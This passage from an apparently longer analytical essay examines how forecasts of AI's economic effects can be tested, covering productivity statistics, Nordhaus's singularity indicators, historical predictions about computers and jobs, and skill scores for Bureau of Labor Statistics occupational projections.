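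Productivity growth also has good and bad decades. Growth in output per hour averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 1.0 per cent in three periods between 1984 and 2017. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.6, about twice what it would be if years were independent. This may be too high, because Aghion and Bunel chose the periods to show a wave and output per hour is not TFP. The table therefore uses both 0.6 and the figure for independent years. It gives the chance that a test on ten years of data would reject the lower forecast if the higher one were true. The test rejects a true forecast 5 per cent of the time.

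| Forecasts of extra TFP growth a year | If years vary independently | If decades vary too |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.07 points | 8% | 6% |
| 0.07 or 0.68 points | 61% | 26% |
| 0.68 or 1.24 points | 55% | 24% |
| 0.07 or 1.24 points | 98% | 62% |

Ten years of TFP data cannot distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from no effect. A test that ignored the data and rejected the no-effect hypothesis at random 5 per cent of the time would detect the forecast effect almost as often. Even if each year's growth were independent of the others, an 80 per cent chance of detecting his 0.07 points would take about 1,260 years of data. Distinguishing his forecast from Aghion and Bunel's would take about 17 years. Only the lowest and highest forecasts are easy to tell apart. These calculations also assume that we know how fast TFP would have grown without AI, and nobody knows that.

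The data could still shift the odds. Suppose TFP grows one point a year faster than expected over the decade. If growth varies independently from year to year, that result favours the prediction of 0.68 points over the prediction of 0.07 by about 45 to one. If average growth also varies from decade to decade, the ratio is only three to one. Economists who disagree about whether productivity growth has long swings would therefore draw very different conclusions from the same data.

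The inputs to Acemoglu's forecast can be checked much sooner than its result. His numbers imply that AI will save about 1.2 per cent of the country's labour by the end of his ten years (27 per cent of the labour in 4.6 per cent of tasks). In the surveys that Meng and Chen used, workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. If those reports are right and the time became extra output, Acemoglu's forecast was too low within a few years. But workers may overestimate the savings, or use the time for longer breaks or for work that nobody needed. The Danish study of chatbot users, which found no change in hours or earnings, gives some reason for doubt. To settle this, researchers could measure the output of teams with and without AI over several months, including the time spent correcting mistakes.

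### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some forecasts about AI and growth are so large that a few years of data would be enough to confirm them. In an economic singularity, machines replace workers so widely, and improve so quickly, that growth keeps speeding up. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of one by asking what would change in US economic data if machines were taking over production, and whether those changes were happening.

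In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated some of Nordhaus's tests and added others, such as tests of interest rates and electricity generation. The table combines its results with Nordhaus's findings, as summarised in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a singularity | What he found | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
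|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information technology's share of capital | Comes to dominate | Rising, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Capital compared with output | Rises ever faster | Slowly falling | Dropped |
| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falling slowly, except computers | Not tracked |
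| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near", which means not before 2100, according to the summary. The Stanford researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because they are unsure which way it should move. In a self-expanding economy each machine might produce more and more, which would lower the ratio. They also dropped tests of how easily capital can replace labour and how much productivity growth the official accounts miss, because both lack timely data.

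In July, six of Stanford's twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of transformation and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". A month earlier, before real interest rates moved from neutral to mild, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong.

The researchers simulate how each indicator would have varied around its 2010 level, and call the evidence strong if the actual figure falls in the top 5 per cent of simulations. Any indicator that has risen steadily for decades will tend to pass, whatever AI does. The researchers chose this test deliberately, because they count a persistent trend as evidence, and they note that capital's share of income is simply continuing its long rise. Haver Analytics uses labour's share of income, the counterpart to capital's, to argue that AI has not yet had an effect. Labour's share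 fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it, and had not resumed a dramatic fall by early 2026.

Nordhaus's method is biased towards putting a singularity too far in the future. He estimated when capital would receive all income by extending the slow rise in its share in a straight line, but a singularity is by definition a departure from such trends. His tests therefore provide good evidence that a singularity has not begun, but poor evidence that one is far off. Productivity growth is the most useful test, since machines that were replacing workers throughout the economy would raise output per hour almost automatically, and a forecast of 10 or 20 per cent annual growth could be confirmed with less than 17 years of data.

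### The figures for 2025

US output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025 as a whole, and by 2.8 per cent between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Optimists and sceptics have both used numbers like these to support their views, mostly by choosing what to compare them with.

In Ma's article, Brynjolfsson says that productivity growth doubled in 2025. That year's 2.2 per cent is about twice the 1.0 per cent of 2008–2017, but it is the same as in 1996–2007 and barely above the long-run average of about 2 per cent. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculated growth of 2.7 per cent a year since the beginning of 2023, when he says it started to accelerate. Starting from that point raises the average. The official average since the business cycle began at the end of 2019 is 2.2 per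 cent, which implies roughly 1.7 per cent a year before 2023.

*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished in The Nightly, based its sceptical case partly on an estimate that productivity grew 1.9 per cent in 2025. The official figure was higher, but not by enough to change the argument. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so a gap of that size can occur without AI. Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from building AI, so it is weak evidence of how productive people become when they use it.

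Fortune (2026) reports that output in the industries that make information technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics took this as a sign of AI's "large contribution to productivity growth". He attributed the earlier job cuts to excess hiring in the pandemic, but noted that the cuts had continued through a boom. The industries' own use of AI is a plausible explanation, since programmers were among its first heavy users. But these industries also sell equipment and computing power for everyone else's AI projects, and higher sales with the same staff would raise their output per worker too. Total factor productivity (TFP) for each industry would separate these explanations better than output per worker does, and a comparison with industries that use AI heavily but don't sell it, such as law and accountancy,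 would be better still.

Quarterly figures are too erratic to test these claims. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported annualised growth of 4.9 per cent (the rate if the quarter's pace had lasted a year) for the third quarter of 2025, but actual growth over the year was 1.9 per cent. The Bureau then raised the 4.9 per cent to 5.2 because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters without changing output. The same revision helped to lift average growth for the whole business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, a change almost three times as large as the annual effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

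## What earlier predictions about computers and jobs got right and wrong

Most forecasts about AI and work can't be checked for years, but forecasts about computers and work date back to the 1940s, and many of those can be checked now. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned around 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he thought office workers were in as much danger as manual workers. US unemployment averaged about 4.5 per cent over the following decade.

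Forecasts like Wiener's contain three separate claims, about what machines will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what will then happen to jobs. Forecasters have often been right about one and badly wrong about another.

### Herbert Simon on machines and full employment

Herbert Simon, an American founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made bold forecasts about machines but calm ones about jobs. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) describes the extreme changes they expected within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the forecast.

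In 1960 Simon wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the company of 1985. He expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought they would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but added, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay at length.

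Simon's prediction for 1985 was about forty years too early. No computer could summarise a letter that year, let alone run a department, and AI systems came close to professionals on GDPval's office assignments only in 2025. But he correctly expected machines to master desk work before they could clear a table, whereas in 2013 Frey and Osborne still ranked managers and lawyers among the workers safest from automation.

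In his most quoted sentence, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, an online list of failed predictions about AI, dates the sentence to 1965, in his book *The Shape of Automation*, while The American Interest dates it to 1956. The deadline was therefore either 1985 or 1976, and the prediction had not come true by either date. The American Interest also wrongly presents the sentence as an echo of Norbert Wiener's warning about unemployment, since Simon did not think that capable machines would put people out of work.

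One of Simon's two reasons was comparative advantage, the principle that firms gain by giving each worker the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if someone else is better at everything. In 1960 he gave the example of computers that are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then use computers for the arithmetic and employ relatively more stenographers. Simon made up these speeds as an illustration, and real jobs changed in the opposite direction. Stenographers have almost disappeared, while the United States still had more than a million accounting clerks in 2018. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to do, but predicting what requires knowing how good machines will be at each task.

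His other reason, from the 1965 book, was about pay. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the argument, which treats the economy as making a single product. Suppose $100 worth of the product takes four hours of work and $50 of capital, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The capital costs $55 with interest, which leaves $45 for the workers, or $11.25 an hour. A new machine makes the same output with one hour of work and $70 of capital. The capital then costs $77 with interest, and competition between firms pushes pay up to the remaining $23 for the hour.

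Simon concluded that while interest rates hold steady, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages". Wages could fall if a technology needed so much capital that interest rates rose sharply. At an interest rate of 30 per cent, the capital in the example would cost $91 and pay would drop to $9. In a comment on the article, the economist Ben Moll says that he and two colleagues overturn Simon's result in this way, by assuming that the supply of capital does not expand freely.

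In 1966 the economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book and argued that automation would eventually cause mass unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4 per cent after fifty years of rapid technical progress, and that "economic institutions, not technology" determined the level of employment. He has been right about employment ever since, but his forecast of incomes was far too high. He expected the average family to have $28,000 a year by 2006, which Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, converts to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. American families averaged less than half of that.

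### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included Heilbroner and the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The group argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. It thought that a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" was already forming, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

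The committee's figures were weak evidence for its case. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year in 1961–63, but the economy was then recovering from a recession, when productivity usually rises quickly. The committee also claimed that private industry had created "through its own efforts" only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. Commentary's *Automation and the State* breaks down almost the same jobs and shows why the number was so small. Governments accounted for 46 per cent, firms supplying governments for 19, nonprofit organisations for 16 and part-time jobs for 14, which leaves 5 per cent. Counting the part-time jobs and the government's suppliers as private raises the total to about 1.6 million.

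Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution could not be wrong about timing because it had refused to describe the "exact pace" of change. But in its covering letter, it predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless the government adopted policies like those it proposed. Congress did not guarantee incomes, and riots broke out in many American cities in the following years. But they happened during a boom, so they are not evidence that machines were causing the disorder by taking jobs.

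In August 1964, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. They rejected the view that machines were about to make paid work obsolete in their 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, and summed up their position as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

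The commission calculated that output had to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment level, because output per hour was growing by 2.8 per cent and the labour force by about 1.5, while working hours were falling by about 0.3. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose, though by less than this calculation implies because productivity grew more slowly than its trend. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. The commission concluded that weak demand had caused the high unemployment and that the government could cure it, mainly through tax cuts. The Vietnam War then increased demand further, so the later fall in unemployment was not a clean test of this conclusion.

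The commission looked only ten years ahead, and it measured how fast technologies had spread. In one sample of 20 innovations, the time from a discovery to recognition of its commercial potential had fallen from 30 years before the First World War to 9 after the Second, and companies then needed about 5 more years to bring the product to market. Another study found that it took between 1 and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy an innovation. The commission inferred that anything likely to have a large effect by 1976 must already be in development, and it correctly expected no sharp break in that decade. It still recommended an income floor for families and government jobs for people who could not find other work.

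### Microchips, clerks and typists

The next alarm came with the microprocessor, a computer's central circuits on a single chip. In 1978 the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast a film about it called *Now the Chips Are Down*. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) quotes the programme listing, which described a machine that reads aloud, a driverless tractor, a production line without people and a warehouse without staff. According to the listing, these had "already arrived" and the chip would "cost millions of jobs".

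British unemployment then rose from between 5 and 6 per cent in 1978 to almost 12 per cent in 1984. The main cause was a deep recession with high interest rates and a strong pound, although someone checking the forecast in 1984 would have thought it had come true. Few British factories yet had much equipment controlled by chips. Unemployment later fell below 5 per cent, and the number of people in work has risen from about 25 million to about 34 million. *The Automated Workplace* notes that the feared mass unemployment never came, except in certain older industrial areas of Britain and the United States. The machines already existed in 1978, but four decades later most warehouses still had staff and most tractors still had drivers.

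Some observers in this period underestimated how fast the technology would improve. *The future of work* (1982), an article in the US government's labour journal, reported that experts expected microprocessors' capabilities to grow at least fourfold within a decade. The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors grew more than twentyfold between 1982 and 1993.

In September 1982, the month US unemployment passed 10 per cent, the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote in *Scientific American* that computers were taking on white-collar jobs, "performing first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks". He thought each business cycle was leaving unemployment higher than the last. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that unemployment fell to 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods, but that Leontief was closer to right about inequality,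 which did rise. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, made his best-known comparison, that the role of human workers would shrink as the role of farm horses had when tractors replaced them.

Leontief's research was less gloomy than his better-known comparison of workers to horses. He and Faye Duchin built a model of the US economy that tracked what each industry buys from the others, and used it to estimate the effect of computers up to 2000. According to a description of their 1986 book, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by then, provided the economy adjusted successfully.

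Forecasters disagreed most about office clerks. When firms first bought computers, people often predicted that clerical jobs would disappear. Riche, a US government economist, reported in *Impact of new electronic technology* (1982) that the number of clerical workers had instead grown by about 85 per cent, from 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980. Clerical work grew faster than computers removed it, and managers started asking for reports that had previously cost too much to prepare.

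*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) found that the number of clerical jobs grew by about 4 million between 1972 and 1982. Roughly 3 million of them came from growth in the whole economy and 600,000 from faster growth in industries that employ many clerks, such as finance. At most 450,000 came from firms using more clerks for the same amount of business. Banks and insurers were already using fewer clerks relative to their business, but their growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as this removed.

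Hunt and Hunt also found a flaw in the more pessimistic forecasts, including Leontief and Duchin's. The forecasters assumed that computers would transform the supply of office services but leave demand on its previous trend, even though cheaper services should attract more customers. Hunt and Hunt expected no significant decline in clerical jobs, which was a good forecast for the following decade but not for the long run. Office and administrative jobs now make up about 12 per cent of US employment, compared with 19 or 20 per cent for clerical workers in 1980, although part of the drop is because statisticians no longer count cashiers in the group.

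The occupation of typist did nearly disappear. It had been among the fastest-growing clerical occupations for two decades, and there were close to a million typists in 1970. By 1980 there were 23 per cent fewer. Fewer than 50,000 Americans now have typing or word processing as their occupation, although far more people type than ever before. Word processors made typing easy enough for managers to do themselves, so they needed fewer typists. For years the decline did not show in the total number of clerks, because other people were taking up new clerical jobs.

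### From *The End of Work* to driverless cars

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted that software would bring the world "ever closer to a near-workerless world". Fabius Maximus' *Let's prepare now for the job apocalypse* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Rifkin expected nearly automated production by the middle decades of the twenty-first century. The number of employed Americans has risen from about 125 million to about 163 million since 1995, which counts against his claim that machines were "quickly replacing" workers in services as well as on farms and in factories. It is too early to call the book a failed forecast, because the middle decades of the century have not arrived.

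The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the opposite mistake in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They sorted work by whether a programmer could write down rules for it, and gave driving in traffic as an example of work that would be hard for computers. They could not imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming cars, because the driver takes in so much at once. That year, the best robot vehicle in a race organised by the US military managed about seven miles of a desert course well over a hundred miles long.

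In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished the DARPA Grand Challenge, and by 2010 Google was testing cars on public roads in California. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write out the rules for driving, but they wrongly concluded that computers therefore couldn't drive. Engineers found ways for computers to learn from examples instead. Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics dates a general change in views about what computers could do to the self-driving demonstrations of 2005.

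Driving jobs have survived so far, and some forecasters overstated the danger to them, partly by counting too many jobs. Handel notes that some estimates put three million American driving jobs at risk from self-driving trucks, but they used a broad category that includes delivery drivers. Only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around building sites, with no long motorway journeys to automate.

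Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chair of the US central bank, studied offshoring, a different threat to office jobs. In *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), he assessed whether workers in each occupation on the official list had to be in a particular place or near particular people. He estimated that firms could move 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs abroad within a decade or two, but stressed that he was not predicting how many they would move. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), the economist Adam Ozimek found that most of the occupations Blinder had identified as offshorable were still growing healthily. Blinder was right that people could do this work from anywhere, but many ended up doing it from home.

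His ranking did identify some of the occupations that shrank. Computer programmers and telemarketers were near the top, and these two shrank most in Handel's figures for 2008 to 2018. Offshoring, software and changes in job titles could each explain part of the decline.

| Prediction | What machines could do | When | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Largely right for desk work, not yet for physical work | About 40 years too early | Right: work continued |
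| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Overstated | Gave no date | Wrong about the national total |
| US commission, 1966 | Right: no sharp break | Right for its ten years | Right |
| BBC's *Horizon*, 1978 | Right about early versions | Gave no date; wide use took decades | Unemployment rose, mostly for other reasons, then fell |
| Leontief, 1982–83 | Right about the direction | Gave no date | Wrong about unemployment, nearer on inequality |
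| Rifkin, 1995 | Still open | Due around 2050 | Wrong so far |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Wrong about driving | Overtaken within about six years | Right so far: drivers remain |
| Blinder, 2007 | Right that the work could move (he studied location, not machines) | Due by about 2027 | Most of the jobs grew; he forecast no losses |

The table does not support the idea that people who understand the machines also understand the labour market. Simon's prediction about computers was off by four decades, but he was right about employment because his view of it did not depend on what computers could do. Levy and Murnane were wrong about whether computers could drive cars, but drivers kept their jobs anyway.

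### Why lists of famous failures mislead

Articles that reassure readers about AI often open with a list of failed predictions, from Wiener and Simon to Hinton on radiologists. These lists show that clever people can be badly wrong, but not how often alarmed forecasters are wrong, because they include only failures. If people had made 100 alarming forecasts about computers and jobs, an editor could compile the same list of 20 failures whether 20 or 95 of the forecasts had failed.

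Fame adds to the selection bias, because forecasts become famous for being bold, and bold forecasts fail more often than cautious ones. Hardly anyone quotes Hunt and Hunt on clerks, or the commission's view that there would be no sharp break before 1976. Akst recalls that in 1956 Bell called predictions of factories without workers and a population without jobs "silly". But Bell expected that many older workers might never find suitable work again and that some industrial districts would become depressed, which describes the American Rust Belt decades before people used the name.

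The lists also leave out optimists' mistakes. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week and 13 weeks of holiday a year, and as late as 1974 the US government worried that leisure might become "the most perplexing problem of the future". A tractor company's 1915 booklet assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. An editor could also fill a list with false reassurances, and its readers would conclude that people always underestimate machines.

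Shortening a forecast to fit a list can change its meaning. AGIRecord includes Simon's sentence about machines but omits his view that employment would hold up, so readers may mistake it for a failed prediction about jobs. Such lists also favour forecasts with short deadlines, since a prediction for 2050 can't yet have clearly failed or succeeded. A fair test would score every forecast in a set chosen before anyone knew the results, as researchers have done with official job projections.

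### The argument from past false alarms

People were already using past failures as an argument in the 1960s. Left and Right's *Automation*, whose subtitle is *The Retreating Catastrophe*, noted that Wiener's "decade or more of ruin and despair" was at least 17 years late. Chicago Booth Review's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* argued that employment had risen continually through two centuries of increasing automation. Both were right about the decades that followed. Written out in full, the argument is:

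1. People have repeatedly predicted that computers would cause mass unemployment.
2. Each time, mass unemployment did not come.
3. It did not come because the economy provided other work for the people whom machines replaced.
4. AI will leave people other work in the same way.
5. Therefore AI will not cause mass unemployment.

**Few independent cases.** Wiener, the Triple Revolution committee, *Horizon*, Leontief and Rifkin raised five alarms. Even if these were five independent tests, each with a 45 per cent chance of ending in mass unemployment, all five would still end without it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But they all concern one technology as it spread through two similar countries, so they are closer to a single long test checked five times.

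Several of the alarms also came during or soon after recessions. Wiener wrote around the time of the 1949 recession, the Triple Revolution committee wrote while unemployment was still high after the 1960–61 recession, and Leontief's essay appeared at the bottom of the worst slump since the 1930s. Unemployment usually falls after a recession, so forecasts of job losses made at such times tend to look wrong a few years later, whatever effect machines are having on jobs.

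A defender of the argument can widen the sample to include steam, electricity, tractors and every other major technology since 1800. With 20 independent cases and no mass unemployment, the highest chance of mass unemployment from each technology that passes the same test falls to 14 per cent. Atkinson and Wu (2017), in *False Alarmism*, took this approach with US job data from 1850 to 2015 and found that the mix of occupations had been changing unusually slowly in recent decades. This is good evidence against claims that the upheaval had begun by 2015, but weaker evidence about the effects of machines developed since then.

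The claim that mass unemployment never came is true of national rates over the long run but false of some groups and places. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for men who had not finished high school. The share of men outside the labour force, who are not counted as unemployed, tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 per cent.

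Machines explain only part of the fall among less-educated men. Imports, early retirement and competition from women and immigrants entering the workforce also contributed. Men without a high-school diploma were also a much smaller and more disadvantaged group in 2009 than in 1969, which exaggerates the fall for them. But the commission had expected something similar. In 1966 it reported that unemployment was concentrated among people with little education, and Akst quotes its worry that technology might leave many of them "stranded". Even if the argument from false alarms is sound, AI could still do to junior office workers what the past half-century did to less-educated men.

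Part of the adjustment was a shorter working week. Leontief noted that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to just under 42 by the mid-1940s. If people had kept working 67 hours, the same output would have needed more than a third fewer of them. The working week has not shrunk at anything like that pace since. The rest of the adjustment came from growing demand, which the commission and Simon both thought depended on government policy and other institutions. The history therefore supports the claim that people find other work if demand keeps up, but not that they always will.

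**Whether AI is like earlier machines.** When spreadsheets took over arithmetic, accountants moved to tasks that spreadsheets could not do. *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) models a race between automation, which removes tasks from people, and innovation, which creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. Employment and labour's share of income can hold steady as long as both continue. In the full model, if capital becomes cheap enough compared with wages, machines end up doing every task. The pattern would also break if machines learned new tasks as quickly as people do, because those tasks would go straight to machines.

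Simon's wage example shows how pay could fall below a living wage even if people kept a comparative advantage and could always find something to do. Suppose firms can choose a machine that turns $80 of capital into $100 of output with no workers. Anyone with savings can now earn 25 per cent, so the interest rate cannot stay at 10 per cent and Simon's condition for rising wages fails. The firm that needs one hour of work must now pay $87.50 for its $70 of capital, which leaves $12.50 an hour for the worker instead of $23. If the workerless machine needs only $60 of capital, the return rises to 67 per cent, and firms that still hire people return to the old method, which uses less capital, and pay about $4 an hour. If the machine needs only $50, these firms have nothing left for wages.

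Canals and railways did not make horses redundant, but engines eventually did almost all of their work. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, used tractors to explain why productivity figures did not show that horses were being replaced. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, output per remaining horse rises, so productivity measured as economists measure it for workers would have risen until the last horse was gone.

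Simon argued that workers differ from horses because farmers bred fewer horses when they needed fewer, but the supply of people does not shrink with demand in that way. Instead, people's pay adjusts and they stay employed. This explains why people might keep their jobs, but in his own model it does not guarantee good pay once a machine can work without them.

The optimists' best reply is that people have said "this time machines can do mental work" before and been wrong. Wiener said it in about 1950, Simon in 1960 and Leontief in 1982, and the Triple Revolution committee quoted the US labour secretary's claim that new machines had skills equivalent to a high-school diploma. Anyone who says it now should explain why they are not making the same mistake. They should also explain why adoption will displace work faster than new work appears, when firms have usually taken years to reorganise around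 a new machine.

People alarmed about AI can accept that record and draw a different conclusion from it. Those forecasts failed mainly because the machines could not do what people said they could. No computer of 1964 had the skills of a high-school graduate, so the following decades showed what happens when computers do arithmetic, filing and typing, but not what happens when they can do most of what a graduate does. Whether such machines would cause mass unemployment is still untested.

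In May 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked leading US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. With responses weighted by their confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed. But more than half expected AI to reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers. The Berkeley economist Aaron Edlin noted that past innovations had not raised unemployment, though he said this time could be different.

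## Scoring forecasts against simple baselines

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has forecast job growth by occupation for about eighty years. Its forecasts cover ordinary occupations as well as threatened ones, so its record is a fairer sample than any list of famous failed forecasts. BLS also checks its projections against what happened. In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, it reports that it correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86 per cent of the time.

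Growth was the usual outcome, though. BLS sorts occupations into 22 major groups, such as management, legal work and production, and 18 of them grew. Someone who knew nothing about these groups could have predicted growth for all 22 and been right 82 per cent of the time.

BLS's score of 86 per cent is only one group out of 22 better than the 82 per cent from predicting that every group grows, and even that difference is uncertain. BLS projected that two groups would decline, and four did. If both of its two were among the four, it got 20 groups right, or 91 per cent. If only one was, it got 18 right, or 82 per cent. No combination gives 86 per cent, so BLS must have counted something differently. It may have beaten the baseline by two groups or by none.

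Predicting that everything will grow is a naive baseline, a forecast made by a simple rule that a serious forecast should beat. Without a baseline for comparison, the percentage of correct forecasts mostly measures how easy the questions were. For example, a weather forecaster in the Sahara can be right almost every day by always predicting no rain.

### How much of the error a forecast removes

Getting the direction right is a crude test, because a forecast of 1 per cent growth passes it even if the occupation doubles in size. A skill score uses the size of the errors:

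skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and one less accurate than the baseline has a negative score.

BLS compares its occupational forecasts with a baseline that assumes every occupation keeps its share of total employment. It scores both by adding up the absolute differences, in percentage points, between forecast and actual shares. For detailed occupations, the total was 19.6 for BLS and 21.1 for the baseline, a skill score of about 7 per cent. For the 22 major groups, the totals were 9.6 and 11.5, a skill score of about 17 per cent.

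Halving these totals gives the share of jobs forecast in the wrong detailed occupation, because each such job counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. That share was about 10.6 per cent for the baseline and 9.8 per cent for BLS. The work BLS did on industries, technology and demand therefore moved fewer than one job in a hundred to the right occupation.

The baseline assumes no change, so its error for any group is the amount by which that group's share changed.

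| Group | Change in share of jobs (baseline's error) | BLS's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.11 points | 2.17 | −3% |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 30% |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 | 8% |
| Business and financial | 1.22 | 1.13 | 7% |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 | 93% |

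BLS did very well on doctors and nurses, probably because population ageing is easy to predict ten years ahead. It did much worse on offices, expecting less than a third of the fall in office workers' share and completely missing the rise in managers' share. The combined skill score for the groups that Anthropic counts as knowledge work is 16 per cent, or 11 per cent without healthcare practitioners.

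Measuring shares also hides one large error. BLS projected that occupations would grow by an average of 6.5 per cent over the decade, but the actual figure was 12.9. BLS attributes the difference to the recovery from the Great Recession and the expansion after the pandemic, since its method assumes steady growth and full employment. The error still matters to a school-leaver who read in 2015 that an occupation would grow slowly, even if the forecast of its share was about right.

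### Extending the past trend

"No change" is a lenient baseline for occupations that have been growing or shrinking for decades. A stricter one assumes that each occupation's share of employment will keep changing at its past rate. In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) tested the projections for the 1980s against this baseline. They measured how fast the share of each of twelve major groups changed between 1972 and 1980, continued that rate to 1989, and compared the result with actual employment.

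The table gives their average errors as a percentage of each group's starting employment. The baseline here assumes that every group grows at the same rate, so shares stay constant.

| Forecast | Average error | Baseline's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, 1966 to 1975 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 59% |
| BLS, 1970 to 1980 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 45% |
| BLS, 1978 to 1990 | 13.2 | 20.9 | 37% |
| Past trend, 1980 to 1989 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 52% |
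| Past trend adjusted for unemployment, 1980 to 1989 | 8.4 | 13.6 | 38% |

Bishop and Carter stress that BLS's error for the 1980s was twice that of the trend. This exaggerates the difference, because the BLS projection started two years earlier and had more change to predict. Skill scores give a fairer comparison, and the trend still scores higher, with 52 per cent to BLS's 37. But it scored that well partly by luck. High unemployment in 1980 temporarily raised the professionals' share of jobs, which made their past growth look faster than it was, and growth in the 1980s happened to match the inflated rate. When Bishop and Carter corrected for unemployment, the trend scored 38 per cent, about the same as BLS.

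So a calculation one person could do in an afternoon matched or beat the BLS's analysis. Bishop and Carter think the agency's method was at fault. BLS had made its earlier, better projections by extending trends in each industry's mix of occupations, then adjusting them where analysts knew of a reason to. In the late 1970s it switched to a new survey that had not run long enough to show trends, so it assumed the mix would stay the same in most industries. Its analysts saw forecasting large change as "going out on a limb".

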